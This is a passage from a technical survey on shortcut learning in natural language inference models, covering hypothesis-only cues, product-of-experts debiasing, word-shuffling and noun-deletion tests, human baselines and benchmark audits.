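The highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 75.8% of entailed pairs, 94.6% of contradictory ones and 96.3% of neutral ones. Du and colleagues see this as a sign that the model attends to only one of the sentences. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they applied the method only to the classifier on top of BERT. The classifier's input is BERT's output, in which the vector of every hypothesis word already contains information from the premise. A high score for *sleeping* might mean that the model is using the word itself, or that the word's vector reflects a comparison with *running* in the premise.

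Du and colleagues also ranked words by local mutual information, which is PMI multiplied by how often the word and the label occur together. For 25.3% of training pairs, the highest-scoring word was in the top 5% of this ranking. They take this as a sign of shortcut learning, but the top of such a ranking is full of very common words, including function words and punctuation. We can't tell whether 25.3% is high or low without knowing how much of MNLI's text those top 5% of words make up.

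### Planted cues

In another experiment, which is easier to interpret, Du and colleagues put an unusual quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailed training pairs, then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When they put the mark in front of every hypothesis in the hard part of MNLI, the model predicted entailment every time, even though both sentences were complete. It still scored 82.0% on ordinary pairs.

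That cue was almost perfectly reliable in training. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) tested a less reliable one. They started each MNLI hypothesis with a digit that matched the correct label 80% of the time. Their recurrent network scored 86.5% on test pairs with the same kind of digit and 69.4% when the digits were random. When the digits were random in training too, it scored 78.9%. The network trained with the 80% digits had therefore learned to use both the digit and the sentences, and its reliance on the digit lowered its score by almost 10 points when the digit no longer predicted the label.

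MNLI's own cues are even weaker. Ravuru and Srivastava found that a hypothesis with a negation word is a contradiction only 53% of the time. Relying on such a cue helps a model much less, so one would expect the kind of partial reliance seen in the editing experiments.

### Training a model not to use a shortcut

If training that discourages a shortcut changes how a model labels the pairs on which the shortcut fails, the model was probably using it before. The best-known method of this kind is the product of experts. Clark and colleagues first train a deliberately limited model that can see only the cue, such as the overlap between the sentences. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them so that they add up to one:

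*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

Here *p* comes from the main model and *b* from the limited one, which is kept fixed. The loss is −log *p̂* for the correct label. After training, the main model makes predictions without the limited one.

Suppose the hypothesis contains *nobody*, and the limited model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The table compares the usual loss with the new one, using natural logarithms. In the last row, the main model gives 0.90 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the others.

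| Correct label | Main model's probability for it | Limited model's | Combined | Usual loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Entailment | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Entailment | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

In the first row, the main model doesn't favor any label, but the loss is small because the limited model predicts the right one. Training therefore does little to teach the main model that *nobody* means contradiction. In the second row, the cue points to the wrong label, and the loss is almost three times as large as usual. Even when the main model gives the right label a 90% probability, as in the last row, that probability still has to rise to outweigh the cue.

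Four groups have compared the product of experts with ordinary training, using BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on HANS:

| Study | HANS, ordinary training | HANS, product of experts | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 | 62.4 | 67.9 | −1.3 |
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | 52.2 | 58.6 | −2.0 |
| Korakakis and colleagues, 2025 | 62.4 | 69.7 | −1.1 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026 | 52.4 | 63.8 | at most −1.2 |

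The third row comes from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025). Its scores are averages over five runs, while the 2021 and 2026 studies averaged three. HANS scores vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points for the 2026 result, and scores from ordinary training differ by 10 points between studies. The exact size of the gains is therefore uncertain, but all four studies found a gain.

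The method adds no new pairs, so MNLI must already contain enough evidence for BERT to learn something better than the overlap heuristic, and ordinary training doesn't fully use it. The new loss also trains the model more on difficult pairs, which might explain part of the gain. RoBERTa-base gained only 3.5 points in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, which fits the other signs that it relies less on overlap.

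For cues in the hypothesis, the effect is much smaller. Du and colleagues measured accuracy on MNLI's hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The product of experts raised it from 75.4% to 77.1%, and their own method, which makes the training labels less certain for pairs with strong cues, gave almost the same result. Even this gain could be inflated, because the main model may learn to treat a cue as evidence against the label it points to, which would help on hard pairs, where the cues point to the wrong label. In one of Clark and colleagues' experiments with planted cues, the main model assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label the cue pointed to, when ignoring the cue would have given about 33%.

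A small gain doesn't prove that a cue was unimportant either. *Peel, Don't Whack* analyses a simplified linear model in which the real evidence and each shortcut add to or subtract from the score of the correct label. Suppose the evidence adds 1, overlap adds 1 and a misleading negation subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5, so the model predicts the correct label. If training removes only the overlap shortcut, the total falls to −0.5 and the model gets the pair wrong. Suppressing one shortcut can make predictions worse on some pairs and better on others, and these effects offset each other in the average.

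*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that debiasing ELECTRA-small, an encoder trained on SNLI, reduced its agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0% of pairs, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the method reweights the training examples instead of multiplying probabilities, and the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The higher figure is impossible if the models agree on only 45.0% of pairs, since two models that are right 57.7% and 89.1% of the time must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8%.

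Korakakis and colleagues report the best recent HANS result, using their own method. For each training pair that is easy for a small model, they mix in part of the vector of a harder pair with the same label, which makes the cue less reliable. With this method, BERT-base scored 75.6% on HANS, and its MNLI score of 84.6% was only 0.3 points below ordinary training. The method also helped larger models, raising RoBERTa-large from 74.7% to 80.1% on HANS. But they also report that ordinary training fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on MNLI when 5% of the training labels were wrong, which is hard to believe. The size of the improvement is uncertain until another group repeats the experiments.

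Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could detect overlap between the sentences from BERT's internal vectors. Their index (higher means easier) was 2.9 after ordinary training, 3.9 after the product of experts and 2.7 after their own method. So a model trained with the product of experts still encodes how much the sentences overlap, even though its predictions depend less on that overlap.

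## What the right answer to a nonsensical pair would be

BERT kept 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI sentence pairs with the nouns removed. This counts against BERT only if a good reader would have done something else, such as refusing to label the pairs or getting many more of them wrong. Researchers have mostly discussed this question for shuffled sentences, which have all the same words in a different order.

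### Three ways to respond

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, argue that a shuffled sentence such as *bars restaurants are There and to close boats* is neither true nor false under any circumstances, so entailment is undefined for it. They describe three systematic ways a model might respond. It could treat all shuffled pairs as meaningless and answer "neutral". It could try to understand them, fail, and guess evenly among the labels. Or it could ignore word order and answer as if the pair were intact. They consider only the first two consistent with the principles of NLI.

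To see which of these responders RoBERTa-large resembles, they fine-tuned it on intact MNLI pairs and then shuffled both sentences of each test pair 100 times, leaving no word in its original position. The first three rows of the table show what the ideal responders would score if the labels were balanced and the responders matched RoBERTa's 90.6% accuracy on intact pairs.

| Responder | Pairs with at least one of 100 shuffles labelled correctly | Average share of shuffles labelled correctly, for pairs it got right when intact |
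|---|---|---|
| Always answers "neutral" | about 33% | about 33% |
| Guesses evenly | almost 100% | about 33% |
| Ignores word order | 90.6% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7% | 70.7% |

The 98.7% sounds alarming but means little, because it takes the best of 100 attempts. The chance that an even guesser gets at least one of them right is:

1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰ > 0.999999

If a model behaved exactly as Sinha and colleagues think it should, it would score even higher than RoBERTa. They acknowledge that picking out the shuffle that gets the correct label requires knowing that label in advance.

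The 70.7% is more informative. It is far above chance, so RoBERTa was not guessing, but well below 100%, so word order did affect its answers. For pairs that RoBERTa got wrong when intact but right in at least one shuffle, the average was 38.3%, where a model unaffected by word order would have scored zero. Combining the two groups gives an accuracy of roughly 67% on a random shuffle, which retains about 60% of RoBERTa's above-chance performance on intact pairs.

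RoBERTa was also very confident. Sinha and colleagues found that the transformers usually gave nearly all the probability to one label on the shuffles they labelled correctly. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) measured an average confidence of 94% for RoBERTa-large on shuffled MNLI pairs. They shuffled only the hypotheses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model that is right about two thirds of the time should not be 94% confident.

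Word order in the training data matters even less. When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on shuffled MNLI pairs, it scored 87.7% on intact pairs, 3 points below normal. Fine-tuning on pairs without nouns causes a similarly small loss, and pre-training on ordinary text probably helps in both cases.

### Structure from neighbouring words

A model could do well on shuffled text by working out some of the original structure. Sinha and colleagues first checked whether the shuffles that models labelled correctly had kept neighbouring words together. The transformers did better on shuffles that preserved more of the original neighbouring word pairs, but they still correctly labelled 66% of the group that preserved the fewest.

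They then looked at word classes. For each word, they listed the *k* classes that most often occur near it in the training data, and the *k* most common near it in the test sentence. The word's score is the proportion that match:

score = (number of classes on both lists) / *k*

If *river* usually has a determiner and a preposition nearby, a shuffle that puts *the* and *in* next to it will score well even if neither word was next to it originally. RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT labelled more shuffles correctly when the shuffles' average score was close to or above that of the intact sentence. Three older kinds of network did not show this pattern.

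Sinha and colleagues suggest that transformers partly reconstruct a shuffled sentence from what they know about each word's usual neighbours. The evidence is only a correlation, and they say it needs further verification. If they are right, some of the accuracy on shuffled pairs comes from knowledge of grammar and is not a good reason to criticise a model.

### Shuffling on GLUE and ANLI

In *Out of Order* (2020), Pham, Bui and colleagues shuffled the words of one sentence per item in six two-label GLUE tasks. They used only items that a model had labelled correctly when intact, with equal numbers of each label, so accuracy on the intact items is 100% and chance is 50%. The results are averages over three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

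| Task | Correct predictions unchanged after shuffling | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 89.4% | 79 |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 68 |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 68 |
| QQP | 83.2% | 66 |
| RTE | 75.7% | 51 |
| CoLA | 50.7% | 1 |

CoLA tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical, so the models were right to change their answers on that task. Among the other tasks, RTE depended most on word order. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words in both sentences of the RTE pairs, RoBERTa-base's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 57.2%, and the model kept only 35% of its above-chance performance.

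Pham and colleagues also found a mechanism for matching words between sentences. A transformer has many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each word draws on each of the others. In RoBERTa-base, 15 of the 144 heads linked similar words, such as *manage* and *managed*, between a QNLI question and its possible answer. Switching off those 15 heads lowered accuracy on intact items from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This is good evidence that RoBERTa uses word matching on intact QNLI items, and this matching would mostly still work if the words were shuffled.

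Shuffling lowers accuracy far more on ANLI. On the first round, RoBERTa-large fell from 73.8% to 35.5%, keeping about 5% of its above-chance performance. When Talman and colleagues shuffled blocks of three words instead of single words, it scored 49.4% and kept 40%. Pham and colleagues report a smaller loss on ANLI, with about 37% kept after shuffling single words, perhaps because they shuffled only one sentence and started from items the model had labelled correctly.

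### How people do on damaged pairs

Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled MNLI pairs to two NLI experts, one of them a linguist. RoBERTa-large had labelled half of the pairs correctly and half incorrectly when they were intact.

| | All 200 | RoBERTa right when intact | RoBERTa wrong when intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 58.1% | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| Second expert | 37.8% | 41.1% | 34.9% |

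The experts were reported to do much worse than RoBERTa, but they were tested only on shuffles that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so its score was 100% by design. Its averages over all shuffles, 70.7% and 38.3%, suggest that it would have scored about 55% on an equal mix of the two kinds of pair, slightly below the first expert and well above the second. The experts might also have scored lower on randomly chosen shuffles, if the ones RoBERTa got right were easier for people too. Only two experts took the test, and their scores differed by 20 points, so it does not establish how well a good reader can do.

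Gupta and colleagues gave crowd workers 450 damaged MNLI pairs and asked them to reconstruct the text as best they could. The workers chose the original label for 35% of the damaged pairs, compared with 77% of intact pairs. Other workers judged about 94% of the sentences with shuffled, sorted or reversed words to be incomprehensible.

RoBERTa-base did much better on pairs with a shuffled hypothesis, giving 79.4% of them the same label as before. Since it had mislabelled 12.7% of the intact pairs, it must have been right on at least 66.7% of the shuffled ones. However, the workers' 35% accuracy covers nine kinds of damage. One replaces half the words with random ones, and another reduces the hypothesis to a single word copied from the premise, which makes the original label impossible to recover. Gupta and colleagues do not give the workers' accuracy for shuffling alone.

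Nobody seems to have measured how well people label pairs without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that human readers found many of the damaged items in the earlier studies difficult or impossible to label, but neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper reports testing people on these items. Their own volunteers labelled only intact pairs.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) came closest to measuring this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They removed words from SNLI hypotheses, starting with those least important to a model, and stopped before its prediction changed. The hypotheses shrank to 1.5 words on average, while the premises stayed intact. In one example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and only *dancing* remains of the hypothesis. The model still predicted contradiction with 71% probability, although most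 people would surely say the premise entails *dancing*.

Here is how accurately crowd workers labelled the pairs:

| Correct label | Intact hypothesis | Reduced hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Average | 69.3% | 47.0% |

People's average accuracy was still almost 14 points above chance, although Feng and colleagues emphasise how much it fell. With only a word or two of the hypothesis, people kept about 38% of their original margin above chance. A preference for one label can't explain this, because it would raise accuracy on that label and lower it on the others. People might do better on pairs without nouns, which usually keep more of the hypothesis, although deleting nouns damages the premise as well.

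A fair comparison of people and BERT on pairs without nouns would let the people study labelled examples first, because BERT was fine-tuned on almost 400,000 MNLI pairs and a crowd worker may never have seen one.

### Training a model to be uncertain

If the right response to nonsense is uncertainty, a model can learn it. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

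The sum runs over the three labels. With natural logarithms, entropy is highest when each label has a probability of one third, where it equals log 3 ≈ 1.10. Entropy is 0.23 when one label has a probability of 0.95 and the others have 0.025 each.

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each MNLI pair together with one shuffled copy. The aim was to make the correct label more probable on the intact pair and to raise the entropy on the copy. The quantity to minimise is therefore:

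loss = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ Σ *H*( *p*(· | *x̃*) )

Here *x* is an intact pair, *y* its label, *x̃* a shuffled pair, and λ the weight of the second term. Sinha and colleagues' paper puts plus signs in front of both terms and minimises the sum. Minimising that sum would train the model to get intact pairs wrong and to be certain about shuffled pairs, so the signs are almost certainly a misprint. Feng and colleagues had already published the same objective correctly, as a quantity to maximise.

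After this training, the proportion of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%. The model had learned to treat shuffled pairs differently. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would score 32.8%, but one guessing evenly among the three labels would score almost 100%, so the result doesn't show that the retrained model was guessing evenly. Perhaps its three probabilities were almost equal and a slight constant preference for one label decided the answer each time. The paper doesn't report the retrained model's probabilities, which would show whether this is right.

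Whether training on damaged pairs lowers accuracy on intact ones may depend on the kind of damage. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base to give high-entropy predictions on all nine kinds of damage they studied, and its accuracy on intact MNLI pairs fell from 87.3% to 86.1%. A model they trained with a fourth label, "invalid", detected 97.1% of the damaged pairs and scored 85.4% on intact ones.

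Learning to reject one kind of nonsense doesn't always carry over to another. A model trained to reject shuffled hypotheses detected 99.6% of new shuffled hypotheses but only 32.9% of those missing half their words. So a model trained to be uncertain about shuffled text might still confidently label pairs without nouns.

Pham and colleagues took a less direct approach, training RoBERTa to detect sentences with two swapped words before fine-tuning it on each task. This training lowered its accuracy on shuffled RTE items from 80.8% to 64.0% and raised its average accuracy on intact ones from 72.2% to 73.2%. The gains on other tasks were tiny, and sentiment classification got slightly worse. Greater sensitivity to word order therefore had little effect on accuracy on intact items.

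### Whether abstaining is better than guessing

Gupta and colleagues think a reliable model should either reject nonsense or label it at random with low confidence. Even "neutral" is wrong in their view, because it describes how two sentences are related, and a shuffled hypothesis isn't a sentence. Pham and colleagues likewise expect a model that understands language to reject shuffled input or perform at chance. The practical argument for rejection or low confidence is strong, because a confident label gives the user no warning that the input was garbled.

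Talman and colleagues conceded in 2022 that their damaged sentences do not express propositions. But they called it a strong claim that inference requires propositions, since MNLI already contains many fragments, such as those from conversations. NLI's working definition of entailment also depends on what a person would typically infer, and people do draw inferences from broken text. Pham and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes disregard word order, especially when one interpretation is much more plausible than the others.

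An even guess also ignores evidence, such as the clash between *not all* and *every single* in one of the noun-less pairs. For *The, or Where the?* and *The of saving*, an even guess seems about right. Entropy training pushes a model towards an even guess in both cases.

Whether to answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. If the reader's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile when:

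*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The deletion tests measure plain accuracy and have no option to abstain, so the penalty for a wrong answer, *c*, is 0, and the best strategy is always to guess, as BERT does. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining scored 0, a reader should answer only when at least 80% sure.

This rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. RoBERTa-large's average confidence is 94%, so it would answer most shuffled pairs even with a 4-point penalty for each mistake. If it answered all of them and got 67% right, it would lose about 0.65 points per pair. Overconfidence is therefore a clearer fault than guessing, and neither side of the argument defends it.

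Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy. All three helped on intact MNLI pairs but barely changed how often damaged pairs kept their original label. A model can become suitably less confident without changing its answer, so the methods may still have worked on damaged pairs. A better test would compare confidence with accuracy on those pairs. The 2021 and 2022 deletion papers report only task scores, so they don't show whether BERT and RoBERTa were as overconfident on text without nouns as RoBERTa was on shuffled text.

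## What the deletion test shows about benchmarks and about understanding

In 2021, Talman and colleagues concluded from BERT's accuracy on damaged sentence pairs that MNLI is a poor test of inference and that BERT labels pairs by picking up cues instead of understanding the sentences. The evidence supports the conclusion about MNLI considerably better than the one about BERT.

### The argument step by step

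Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Without nouns, nobody can recover what the two sentences mean.
2. Models still label many of these pairs correctly.
3. So on these pairs the models are using something other than meaning.
4. Whatever they are using is also present in the intact pairs.
5. So a high score on the intact benchmark does not show that a model draws inferences.

People often add a stronger conclusion:

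6. The models do not draw inferences.

Premise 1 is the weakest. Talman and colleagues wrote that inference on such pairs "cannot rely on meaning", but they did not test any readers, and some of the pairs still make partial sense. How much this weakens the premise depends on how many do. If a careful reader worked out half of the noun-less pairs and guessed the rest, they would score about 67%, leaving only 3 points of BERT's 69.8% to explain some other way. Anyone who argues that meaning survives or can be guessed is objecting to this premise.

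Premise 2 is well supported for MNLI, doubtful for ANLI, and false for RTE, so the argument applies to particular benchmarks and not to NLI in general.

Hypothesis cues, word matching and memorisation are all candidates for the "something other than meaning", so they are not objections to step 3. Memorisation would also make a high score poor evidence of inference, but the fault would then lie in the model's training data rather than in how annotators wrote the pairs.

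Premise 4 is true almost by definition. A script computes the damaged pair from the intact one, so any pattern in the leftover words was already in the intact pair. But a model doesn't have to use every available pattern.

Step 5 applies only when the leftover cues are enough to produce the score in question. BERT scored 83.7% on intact pairs but 73.4% on pairs without nouns, even when trained for them. A model could therefore score 73% on MNLI without using the nouns, but a score of 84% suggests that it used them. Even then, it might be using nouns such as *cat* and *animal* merely as cues, so step 5 still holds.

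Conclusion 6 does not follow. It requires models to treat intact pairs as they treat damaged ones, and the edited premises count against that, since RoBERTa labelled 73% of those pairs correctly when cues in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. One can express the difference between 5 and 6 as odds:

odds that the model infers, given its score = prior odds × *P*(score | it infers) / *P*(score | it only uses cues)

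Suppose a model that infers has a 90% chance of reaching some high score, and a model that only uses cues has a 10% chance. Seeing the score then multiplies the odds that the model infers by 9. If the deletion results lead us to raise the cue-based model's chance to 60%, the score multiplies those odds by only 1.5. It is still evidence that the model infers, but much weaker evidence.

### Whether a small drop marks a poor dataset

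Talman and colleagues also proposed a rule for judging datasets. If accuracy stays high after deletion, the dataset probably contains artefacts, and if it falls a lot, the dataset is a proper challenge.

A model can do well on damaged sentences by using legitimate evidence. In SST-2, a model decides whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. One review with its nouns removed reads *it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding*, which is still clearly favourable, and the surviving words are the evidence a reader should use. Judging datasets by how much performance survives deletion would nevertheless rank SST-2 as worse than MNLI, because RoBERTa-base kept 84% of its above-chance performance on SST-2 without nouns and 72% on MNLI. Talman and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that fragments are not necessarily a problem for sentiment analysis.

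They also checked how often such evidence survives, using NRCLex, a tool that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms. RoBERTa labelled 761 sentences correctly with their nouns deleted, and NRCLex found the right sentiment in 383 of them, or 50%. When adjectives were deleted as well, RoBERTa labelled 672 correctly, and NRCLex found the right sentiment in only 125 of those, or 19%.

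The fall to 19% suggests that the tool wasn't guessing at random between the two labels, because random guesses would have stayed near 50%. It probably found no clear sentiment in many sentences. RoBERTa was still right about 77% of the time without nouns and adjectives (the counts imply 872 sentences in all), so it must have used words or combinations of words that the tool missed, as well as some luck. The tool is also crude. In the paper's example, it labels a review containing *unclassifiably awful* as positive. The paper gives no figure for the sentences that RoBERTa got wrong, as with the leftover paraphrases in MRPC, so we can't tell how much the surviving sentiment words helped.

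Talman and colleagues conclude that models can do well on SST-2 without understanding whole sentences. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to use SST-2 to test sentence understanding. SST-2 may still be a good test of sentiment, because high accuracy after deletion is a fault only if the remaining words shouldn't count as evidence for the label, and we can't determine that from the accuracy alone.

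### Whether a large drop marks a good dataset

The other half of the rule fails in an invented case. Suppose annotators put *cat* in every contradiction, *animal* in every entailment and *poodle* in every neutral hypothesis. A model could score 100% from these three words alone. Deleting the nouns would reduce its accuracy to chance, so the dataset would pass the deletion test despite the shortcut.

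Among the real datasets, the rule favours ANLI, but ANLI's large drops could have other causes, such as its low starting accuracy. When the nouns were deleted, only ANLI's first round lost more accuracy points than MNLI. The other two rounds look better than MNLI only when their drops are divided by their small margins above chance.

Those margins are small partly by design. Nie and colleagues report that the BERT model writers had to fool in the first round scored 0% on that round's test set, and that the kind of RoBERTa model writers faced in the third scored 20.4%, well below chance. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that one can learn nothing about a model's ability from its absolute score on such a dataset. For any imperfect model, one could build a test set on which it scores zero. The same is possible for a careful human annotator, because annotators often disagree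 for good reasons and the majority vote counts as correct.

The subject matter of the pairs is another cause. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had one expert annotate all 3,200 development pairs with the kinds of reasoning that determine each label. The table shows two of these kinds alongside the share of above-chance performance that RoBERTa-large lost when numerals were deleted from the test pairs.

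| Round | Label depends on numbers | Label depends on who or what the text refers to | Performance lost without numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 40.8% | 24.5% | 37% |
| R2 | 38.5% | 29.4% | 33% |
| R3 | 20.3% | 27.5% | None |

The losses follow the share of number-based labels fairly closely, although the third-round figure is unreliable because the model was barely above chance before the deletion. In one pair, the passage describes a 2004 remake of the 1978 film *Toolbox Murders*, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The label is entailment because the year was 2019. Nobody could work that out without the numerals, even if the dataset had no artefacts.

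Williams and colleagues suggest that the first round has so many such pairs because its BERT model was easy to fool with numbers. If so, the quality that the deletion test appears to measure partly reflects a weakness of one model from 2018.

How good a dataset looks on the deletion test can also depend on which words are deleted. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results for RoBERTa-base, RTE looks much better than MNLI when the nouns are deleted, but no better when the verbs are.

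A more defensible rule would treat high accuracy on pairs without their content words as evidence against a dataset only if models label those pairs much better than practised readers do. The human results needed for this comparison are still missing.

### The recommended checks

Talman and colleagues do not rely on deletion alone. In 2021 they recommended four checks as a minimum for any new NLI dataset:

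| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train on hypotheses alone | Cues in the wording of the hypothesis | Cues that need both sentences |
| Shuffle the words | Labels that a model can predict without word order | Cues that depend on word order |
| Swap premise and hypothesis | Models that ignore the direction of entailment, or tie a cue to one of the two positions | Cues that work in both directions |
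| Delete a word class | Labels that a model can predict without those words | Cues in the deleted words |

The swapping test comes from Haohan Wang, Da Sun and Eric Xing. Swapping the two sentences in a pair should leave a contradiction label unchanged, because contradiction holds in both directions, but it should usually change an entailment label, because entailment usually holds in only one. A model that merely matched words would still answer "entailment" after the swap. According to Talman and colleagues, all but one of the models that Wang's group tested changed their answer on swapped entailments, but they also wrongly changed many answers on contradictions.

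The test assumes that neutral pairs, too, keep their label when the sentences are swapped, which isn't always true. If the premise is *The dog is outside* and the hypothesis is *The poodle is outside*, the pair is neutral, but swapping them makes it an entailment. Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, since they entail each other and so keep their label when swapped. Only the results for contradictions are easy to interpret.

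Passing all four checks would not prove a dataset clean, because they can miss planted code words that work only in combination. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis now recommend reporting deletion results together with a hypothesis-only analysis and, if possible, results on items written after the models' training data were collected. The new items are the more important addition, because none of the four checks can detect memorisation.

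### Audits of other benchmarks

Researchers still use tests that remove part of the input, and have extended them well beyond NLI. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. Their classifier never saw the questions and used only six features of an answer, including its length, how many negation words it contains and how often it hedges. It distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Without the count of negation words, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

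Namjoo and colleagues also address the old dispute about negation, conceding that a negative answer is often the right response to a question about a misconception. To test whether the cues mislead models, they had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features typical of true answers. They trained classifiers on top of nine existing models. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on these pairs after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on a cleaned set of 476 questions. The cleaned set gave a statistically reliable improvement for five of the nine classifiers.

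The same six features were also tested on 13 other benchmarks. They reached an AUC of 0.641 on MNLI and 0.591 on SNLI, where 0.5 is chance, and scored lower still on ANLI. Classifiers given the hypothesis text usually show the opposite order, doing better on SNLI than on MNLI. The likely reason for the difference is that many of SNLI's cues are content words such as *sleeping* and *outdoors*, which six features about negation, hedging and length can't detect.

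*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) studies fact-checking datasets, whose third label, "not enough information", resembles "neutral". Some datasets create items with this label by replacing the evidence with a placeholder. A DeBERTa model trained on placeholders identified these items perfectly. When it received real evidence that was on topic but inconclusive, it never predicted the label, and on 54 such items checked by people it gave the label an average probability of 1.3%. It had learned to detect missing evidence rather than insufficient evidence. This failure is easier to interpret than the results of the deletion tests because the evidence was changed but still readable.

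A similar check exists for benchmarks that combine images and text. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes a "blind run", which repeats the test with the images removed and the text unchanged. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) argues that this isn't enough, because it doesn't show what a model could learn from regularities in the test questions. It proposes training a model on the text of some test questions and testing it on the others. The two checks differ much as, in NLI, removing content words only at test time differs from removing them in both training and testing.

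### Form, meaning and understanding

The deletion papers appeared during a wider argument about whether language models understand anything. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as recovering that intention from the expression. They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation, because text contains the expressions but not the intentions.

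Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and can imitate one of them in small talk. It fails when the other asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, because it has never connected the word *stick* with any object.

The deletion results do not bear directly on Bender and Koller's argument, although people often cite the two together. Bender and Koller explicitly exclude systems trained on tasks whose labels specify how two texts are related in meaning, and BERT fine-tuned on MNLI is such a system. Their main claim also has no implications for benchmark scores. As Bowman points out, a translation system with a rich internal model of the world would still lack meaning in their sense if it had built that model from text alone. BERT's accuracy without nouns therefore does not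 support their claim, just as a perfect score on a benchmark with no artefacts would not refute it.

They do offer one practical test that applies to MNLI. If a system matches the gold labels more often than annotators agree with each other, the task probably has artefacts. RoBERTa-large scores about 91% on MNLI, while individual annotators matched the gold label 88.7% of the time. This is only weak evidence, because the gold label is a majority vote, and a model that predicts the majority well can beat individual annotators without using any artefact.

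Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, worries about the opposite mistake, which he calls underclaiming. Researchers still cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. In a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pre-trained models, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test of common-sense reasoning with few training examples, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

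He thinks this does practical harm. A company that sees its system working will stop listening to researchers who say the system understands nothing, even when they warn about real problems such as bias. Understating what models can do also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

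The MNLI deletion result holds up well under this rule. It was first shown with BERT-base, but newer models, including the large language models of 2026, also keep much of their performance when nouns are deleted. Conclusion 6 holds up less well, because the evidence that models rely on shortcuts in intact sentences is strongest for BERT, which did far worse on HANS than GPT-4o.

The deletion papers' claims about understanding have become more cautious. In 2021, Talman and colleagues wrote that models pick up on cues "rather than understanding the meaning of the sentences". In 2022, they concluded only that most GLUE tasks don't require understanding. By 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis held that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". They regard understanding as a matter of degree, and as sufficient but not necessary for a high score on MNLI.

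This is much closer to what the experiments support, though both parts need adjusting. A score can rule out some explanations. The best hypothesis-only model reaches 62% on MNLI, so a model that scores 91% is evidently not relying on the hypothesis alone. Understanding may also not be quite sufficient for a high score. If Grok 4.7 did so much worse on MNLI than on the new pairs in the same style because of ambiguous labels, a high score on MNLI also requires knowing how its annotators tended to decide doubtful cases. A model can learn this from the training data but not from understanding the sentences.
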